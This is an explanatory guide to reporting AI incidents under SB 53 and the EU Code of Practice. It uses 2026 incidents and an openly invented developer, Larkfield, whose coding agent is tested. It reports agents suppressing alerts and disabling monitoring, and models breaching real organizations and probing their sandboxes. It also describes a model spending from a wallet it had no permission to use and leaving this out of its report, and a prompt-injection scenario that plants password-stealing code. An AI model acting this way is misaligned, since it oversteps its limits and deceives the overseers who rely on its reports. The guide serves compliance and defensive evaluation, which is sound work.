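On 10 August, Jonathan Snow of Cal OES told a state hearing that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53, according to Mission Local. His view carries weight because Cal OES receives the reports, but it is not a court ruling. He spoke before METR published its investigation later that month.

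The event appears to meet the Code's definition, which includes cyberattacks, unless the breach was not "serious". This is analysis, as no European authority has published a ruling. Counting from 20 July, the deadlines would have been:

| Rule | Deadline | Does it appear to apply? |
|---|---|---|
| New York, 72 hours | 23 July | No; the act was not yet in force, and its definition is the same as California's |
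| EU Code, 5 days | 25 July | Yes |
| California, 15 days | 4 August | No, according to the Cal OES official |

OpenAI's public statement on 21 July came before all three dates, but a blog post does not replace a report to an authority. Many details came out later. Fortune reports that OpenAI staff first revealed at a security conference in August that the agents had worked together through message boards. The Code's four-weekly updates suit an investigation where details emerge over time better than a single short form does.

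Each of these deadlines starts when the developer discovers the incident, so developers have little incentive to look for one. According to The Next Web, a breakout by OpenAI's agents had gone on for months before the attack. If a developer doesn't notice such a breakout, no deadline starts. A useful incident report therefore states how long the developer took to notice the incident and whether its own monitoring or an outsider detected it.

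OpenAI later disclosed that agents inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. This is closer to the fourth kind of incident because it involves the developer's own controls. Whether it qualifies would depend on facts such as whether the agents used deception and whether OpenAI had designed a test to provoke the behaviour.

### The organizations breached in Anthropic's tests

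On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organizations during cybersecurity tests. Anadolu Agency reported in July 2026 that the models were Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model, and that software from Mythos 5 ran on 15 outside systems. Anthropic had misconfigured the tests, which dated back to April.

These breaches also appear to fall outside the state definition. Nobody has reported deaths, injuries or damage near $1 billion. Deception would be harder to show than in OpenAI's case, because a model in a badly configured test may attack a real system that it mistakes for part of the exercise. The Code's five-day category has no exception for such mistakes and depends only on whether the model's involvement led to a serious breach. The breaches therefore probably fall into that category if they were serious enough, though no authority has published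 a ruling on them.

More than three months passed between the earliest tests and the disclosure. This gap alone doesn't prove that any report was late, because the deadline depends on when Anthropic became aware of each breach.

### When an agent gets in but damages nothing

Agents can also enter sensitive systems without causing visible damage. Suppose an agent under test gets into a government health-insurance portal, reads 200 people's records and changes nothing. The state laws would not require a report unless the agent had deceived its developer in the way the fourth definition describes.

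Under the Code, the two-day deadline would not apply, because the portal kept working. The event could be a serious cybersecurity breach, which has a five-day deadline. It could also infringe duties that protect people's privacy, which has a 15-day deadline. The developer should follow the shorter deadline. If the agent had found a way in but stopped before using it, the event would probably be a near miss. The developer would not have to file an incident report but might have to update its Model Report.

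### What the developers changed afterwards

OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models intended for release, Axios reported in August 2026. It also began to rewrite its safety rules, tested its production safeguards against the July attack, and later agreed to give outside evaluators deeper access.

Anthropic stopped external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its August 2026 post *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. *Anthropic Resumes External AI Cybersecurity Testing After Claude Incidents*, by the compliance vendor Captain Compliance, reports that Anthropic has since restarted the external tests and now imposes security requirements on the evaluators. The article describes the new approach as several layers of protection, so that the model's guardrails are no longer the only control. This change is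 sensible because the guardrails are often off during capability tests.

Neither company's changes settle what to do with results from a faulty test environment. If an agent had internet access that its testers didn't know about, it could have looked up answers, and its capability score may be too high. The testers may also have missed times when the agent went out of bounds if they examined only what happened inside the sandbox. Under the Code, developments that materially undermine the external validity of earlier tests are a ground for updating the Model Report. SB 53 has no such duty to correct a transparency report, but it is good practice to list the affected tests in the system card, rerun them in a repaired environment and publish both sets of results.

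## A worked example of a report on a coding agent

The company Larkfield, its model Tern 3, and all the figures and documents attributed to Larkfield below are invented. Larkfield is a large frontier developer that has signed the EU Code of Practice. On 14 December 2026, it releases Tern 3 as a coding agent called Tern Code, which runs on Larkfield's own servers. Customers can't get the model in any other form.

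### The agent in its two settings

Tern Code has a command line, a web browser and write access to customers' repositories, which store a program's code and its history.

| | With approval | Unattended |
|---|---|---|
| Commands and code changes | User approves each one | No approval |
| Web | Any page; user approves forms and log-ins | Any page, read only |
| Longest run | 2 hours | 12 hours |
| Copies per customer | 1 | 200 |
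| Monitoring | A second model can block a command | Same |
| Repositories | Any that the user can change | One per task, within the reach limit |

The reach limit, which Larkfield's servers enforce, blocks unattended work on any software that more than 1,000 organizations install and stops the agent from writing outside the assigned repository.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* separates safeguards in the model, such as training against prompt injection, from safeguards in the product, such as a sandbox. The reach limit is a product safeguard, so if Larkfield later sold Tern 3 through an API, customers' own agents would run without it.

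Larkfield concentrates its tests on the unattended setting because nobody checks the agent's actions there. In the approval setting, people can still approve actions carelessly. Exame's *A Anthropic tentou fazer o Claude quebrar as regras* (2026) reports that Anthropic acknowledges this problem.

### A risk scenario

Larkfield wrote this scenario before it added the reach limit:

*The maintainer of a popular software package leaves the agent to fix bugs overnight. A web page that the agent consults contains hidden instructions to add a few lines that steal passwords. The agent adds them and publishes the new version. 20,000 companies install it and lose $60,000 each on average, or $1.2 billion in total.*

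The loss exceeds SB 53's $1 billion threshold and comes from a single release. Nobody was supervising the agent, so the attack also meets the condition of no meaningful human oversight.

### Three results

The intervals use the methods described earlier for small samples and for tests without failures.

| Test | Result | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated attack on a company network | Completed in 4 of 20 runs | 8% to 42% |
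| Instructions hidden in web pages | Agent obeyed in 6 of 400 attempts | 0.7% to 3.2% |
| Unattended work with a forbidden shortcut | No unauthorized action in 300 runs | Upper bound 1% |

An expert would need about 12 hours for the network attack. The network had no defenders, and Larkfield ran a version of Tern 3 that doesn't refuse, with filters off and up to 50 million tokens per run. All four successes came within the first 25 million tokens, so a larger budget would probably not have helped much.

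Before each run, testers confirmed from inside the network that they could not reach the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) shows why this check matters. It adds a fourth incident to the three breaches described earlier, and in all four, Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access. Anthropic first searched roughly 141,000 transcripts but missed some of the runs that were connected to the internet, and found the fourth incident only later.

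For the injection test, Larkfield built 40 web pages and made ten attempts on each with the monitor on, rewriting the hidden text after every failure. The six successes came from four pages, so the attacker succeeded on 10% of pages but in only 1.5% of attempts. The interval in the table is somewhat too narrow because it treats the attempts as independent.

In each of the 300 unattended runs, the agent had an ordinary coding task and could take a forbidden shortcut, such as using another team's password. Its standing instructions stated the rules. In 90 runs, Tern 3's output mentioned that the run might be a test. For the other 210, the upper bound on the rate of taking the shortcut is 1.4%.

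Anthropic's Siren evaluation gives good reason to publish both of these details. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes giving Claude models routine tasks in deliberately weakened sandboxes, with something useful outside. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Tests Whether AI Agents Can Be Tempted To Go Rogue* (2026), recent models reached or looked outside the sandbox in 21% to 32% of more than 1,700 scenarios, but in about 2% or less when the instructions described the sandbox and its rules. They misused what they found in only 0.6% to 1.6% of scenarios.

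Clubic's *Anthropic a tendu 1 700 pièges à Claude pour voir s'il s'échappe* adds that the recent models suspected they were being tested in 43% to 67% of scenarios, and that the researchers don't know whether suspicion or training explains the models' caution. It is also unclear which of the two explains Larkfield's 300 clean runs.

### The decision to release

Only the network attack is relevant to the threshold in Larkfield's framework. A model reaches the second cyber tier if it can complete, in half of its attempts, an attack that would take an expert at least eight hours. METR's example framework uses a similar threshold. Larkfield treats the tier as reached if the upper end of the 95% interval for the success rate is 50% or more. With four successes in 20 runs, the upper end is 42%. Five successes would have raised it to 47% and six to 52%, so two more would have put Tern 3 in the second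 tier.

Few published reports let a reader work this out. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review of an Anthropic system card, thezvi asks what higher biology score would have triggered the next threshold.

The injection result can't support the release by itself. If 100 agents read a hostile page and each has an independent 1.5% chance of obeying it, the chance that at least one obeys is:

1 − 0.985^100 ≈ 0.78

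Anthropic likewise describes a 1% attack success rate as a "meaningful risk". The attacker in the scenario needs only one success, so Larkfield has to limit the damage one hijacked agent can do.

The conclusion therefore depends on the reach limit. If at most 1,000 organizations install the software and each loses $60,000, the total loss is at most $60 million. A single hostile page would have to hijack agents working on 17 of the largest permitted packages to cause more than $1 billion in damage. Larkfield judges this very unlikely, but identical agents may react to the same page in the same way, so it has to state its assumption that no page will hijack that many.

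The 300 clean runs provide little evidence about the risk of a catastrophe and more about the rate of everyday accidents. Larkfield expects 10,000 unattended tasks a day. At the upper bound of 1%, that would mean 100 unauthorized actions a day. The true number may be far lower, because the test tasks contained more temptations than ordinary work does, but the result doesn't rule out 100. To bring the bound down to one a day, Larkfield would need about 30,000 clean runs.

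It releases the agent and keeps checking trajectories for unauthorized actions. If it finds any, it could give the agent a tool for reporting gaps in its sandbox. In Siren, such a tool lowered the share of scenarios in which models reached outside the sandbox by 7 to 33 percentage points, according to Clubic.

Larkfield also records what would overturn its decision:

- a better scaffold raises the network result to six or more successes in 20 runs;
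- anyone gets round the reach limit, or customers gain the ability to switch it off;
- Larkfield offers Tern 3 outside its own product;
- one page hijacks agents at several customers;
- a second reading of the 300 trajectories finds an unauthorized action that the scoring missed.

### A passage for the California report

The transparency report would give the release date, languages and other basic facts elsewhere, and would cover other catastrophic risks separately. Its passage on cyber risk might read:

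> We built Tern Code to write, test and repair software. It can run commands, write to repositories and browse the web, either with the user's approval or unattended. Unless we state otherwise, we tested the release version, Tern 3.0. A model reaches our framework's second cyber tier when it completes, in half of its attempts, an attack that would take an expert at least eight hours. We treat the tier as reached if the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the success rate is 50% or more. A version without refusals or filters completed a 12-hour attack on an undefended network in 4 of 20 runs (95% interval 8% to 42%), so it did not reach the tier. Six successes would have been enough. In the unattended setting, with our monitor on, the agent obeyed instructions hidden in web pages in 6 of 400 attempts (0.7% to 3.2%), on 4 of 40 pages. In 300 other runs we saw no unauthorized action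 (upper bound 1%, or 1.4% without the 90 runs in which the model mentioned a test). We expect 10,000 unattended tasks a day, so we cannot rule out as many as 100 unauthorized actions a day. We accept the remaining risk because the agent cannot work unattended on software that more than 1,000 organizations install. Customers cannot switch off this limit. A security company we paid tried for 20 business days to bypass it and failed. The company chose its own methods and could publish without our approval. Our safety committee approved the release on 10 December 2026, as our framework requires.

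SB 53 does not require the intervals, the number of runs or the daily estimate, which are good practice.

### A weak version of the same passage

Larkfield could have described the same tests like this:

> We tested Tern Code extensively for cyber and agentic risks, with help from outside experts. The model stayed below our framework's second cyber tier. It strongly resisted prompt injection and took no unauthorized actions in testing. Robust safeguards protect our users.

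| Wording | What is missing |
|---|---|
| "tested Tern Code extensively" | Model version, setting, tools and number of runs |
| "support from outside experts" | What they tested, for how long and with what access |
| "remained below" the tier | The threshold, the score and how close it came |
| "strong resistance" | Number of attempts, success rate and whether the monitor was on |
| "no unauthorized actions" | The upper bound, the expected number of tasks and the runs in which the model mentioned a test |
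| "Robust safeguards" | Which one the decision depends on, and who can switch it off |

A reader also needs to know where the hidden instructions appeared. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 injection attempts in a restricted coding environment, but that repeated attempts usually succeeded when the same model controlled a graphical interface.

Real system cards contain similar phrases. Anthropic states that Opus 5 "performed comparably to or better than" its predecessor across its agentic safety tests. That wording is reasonable in a summary supported by detailed results, but Larkfield's weak version provides none. OpenAI's card for GPT-6.2, as thezvi quotes it, at least names the threshold each model meets.

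Nothing in the weak version is plainly false, and it might pass as a summary under SB 53. The attorney general could still argue that it misleads readers about unattended use. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) explains that the act gives customers no right to sue over such a violation.

### What the EU Model Report would add

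The AI Office would get the same three results with much more of the evidence. For Tern Code, the Model Report would add:

- how Larkfield trained Tern 3 and how its own staff use the model, including to build or test other models;
- the model specification and the standing instructions for both settings;
- an assessment of harmful manipulation;
- an estimate of how likely the password-stealing scenario is and how much damage it would cause;
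- the injection result with the monitor off, and the possible damage without the reach limit;
- at least five random trajectories from each test, plus the six successful injections and the four completed attacks;
- the safety margin, the assumption about 17 packages and the foreseeable conditions that would overturn the decision;
- the security company's report, if available, and the reason for choosing that company;
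- the protection of the model's weights, and Larkfield's plans for the model over the next six months.

Because the monitor was on, Larkfield's 1.5% could come from a model that resists attacks or from a weaker model with a good monitor. In Anthropic's tests of its browser extension, attacks succeeded 8.0% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5 alone and 1.4% of the time with improved safeguards.

Larkfield supplies the successful injections separately because five random trajectories from 400 would include one of them only about 7% of the time.

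### Adding a payment tool

In March 2027, Larkfield wants to let the unattended agent buy software licences and rent servers, spending up to $500 per task, with no change to the weights. If 1% of 10,000 daily tasks led to a wrong payment of $500, customers would lose $50,000 a day. That loss is far below the catastrophic threshold, but a hijacked agent could also rent servers for an attack, and the reach limit was not designed to prevent that.

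An incident at OpenAI suggests what to test. According to Kiến Thức's *AI OpenAI tự biện minh rồi lấy tiền từ ví crypto lạ*, a research model had to install a program on a test version of the Ethereum network and could not get enough free test tokens. It tried published recovery phrases, checked 362 addresses and spent tokens from a wallet it had no permission to use. Its reasoning shows it considered whether this was ethical and went ahead because the tokens had no real value.

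The model did not mention the wallet in its final report, and OpenAI discovered the incident only three months later. thezvi also quotes OpenAI's finding that the GPT-6.2 models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when reporting their work. Larkfield therefore has to compare the agent's closing message with the payment records.

| Test or document | What Larkfield does |
|---|---|
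| Network attack | Keeps the result and adds runs in which the agent can rent servers |
| Prompt injection | Repeats the test with false invoices and hidden payment requests |
| Unattended runs | Repeats them with chances to overspend or use someone else's money |
| Safeguards | Keeps the test of the reach limit and tests the new spending limit |
| Agent description and standing instructions | Updates both |
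| State transparency report | Publishes a new one if its framework treats the tool as a substantial modification, and otherwise a dated addendum |
| EU Model Report | Completes a full risk assessment and updates the report before releasing the tool |

The addendum is good practice, but the EU update is necessary because the case for release was based on the assumption that the agent could cause harm only through a repository.

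### Checklist for a writer or reviewer

METR's example framework marks which passages come from the Code, from SB 53 or from neither, and the checklist labels its items in a similar way. "Law" means the three state acts, once they apply, and "Code" means the EU's voluntary Code. No item is based on California's November 2026 proposals.

| Check | Basis |
|---|---|
| **Description** | |
| The public report gives all seven basic facts, including intended uses and restrictions | Law |
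| The developer lists tools, permissions and limits for each setting, and who can change them | Good practice |
| The Model Report includes the model specification and standing instructions | Code |
| **Tests** | |
| Each main scenario ends in a named harm and lists the safeguards that must fail | Good practice |
| The developer has made every assessment that its framework promises | Law (large developers) |
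| Tests use scaffolds and tools like those of users and attackers | Code |
| Testers have confirmed what the test network can reach | Good practice |
| The developer has tested the safeguards under attack where the decision depends on them | Code |
| Independent evaluators have tested the model, or the developer explains why not | Code |
| **Results** | |
| The public report summarizes the risk assessments, their results and other steps under the framework | Law (large developers) |
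| It states the extent of outside evaluators' involvement | Law (large developers) |
| It gives the model version, number of runs and interval for each result | Good practice |
| It states how often the model mentioned a test | Good practice |
| It converts upper bounds into actions per day | Good practice |
| The Model Report compares the risk with and without safeguards | Code |
| It includes at least five random trajectories per relevant evaluation, and any others that matter | Code |
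| **Decision** | |
| The public report states what score would have crossed the threshold | Good practice |
| It names the safeguard that the decision depends on, and who can switch it off | Good practice |
| The Model Report gives the safety margin and the conditions that would overturn the decision | Code |
| **Publication and changes** | |
| No statement about catastrophic risk is materially false or misleading | Law |
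| The developer explains redactions and keeps the full text for five years | Law |
| It keeps the trajectories behind every published result | Good practice |
| It publishes a new report before or when it deploys a substantially modified model | Law |
| It completes a new assessment before releasing a tool that undermines the case for release | Code |
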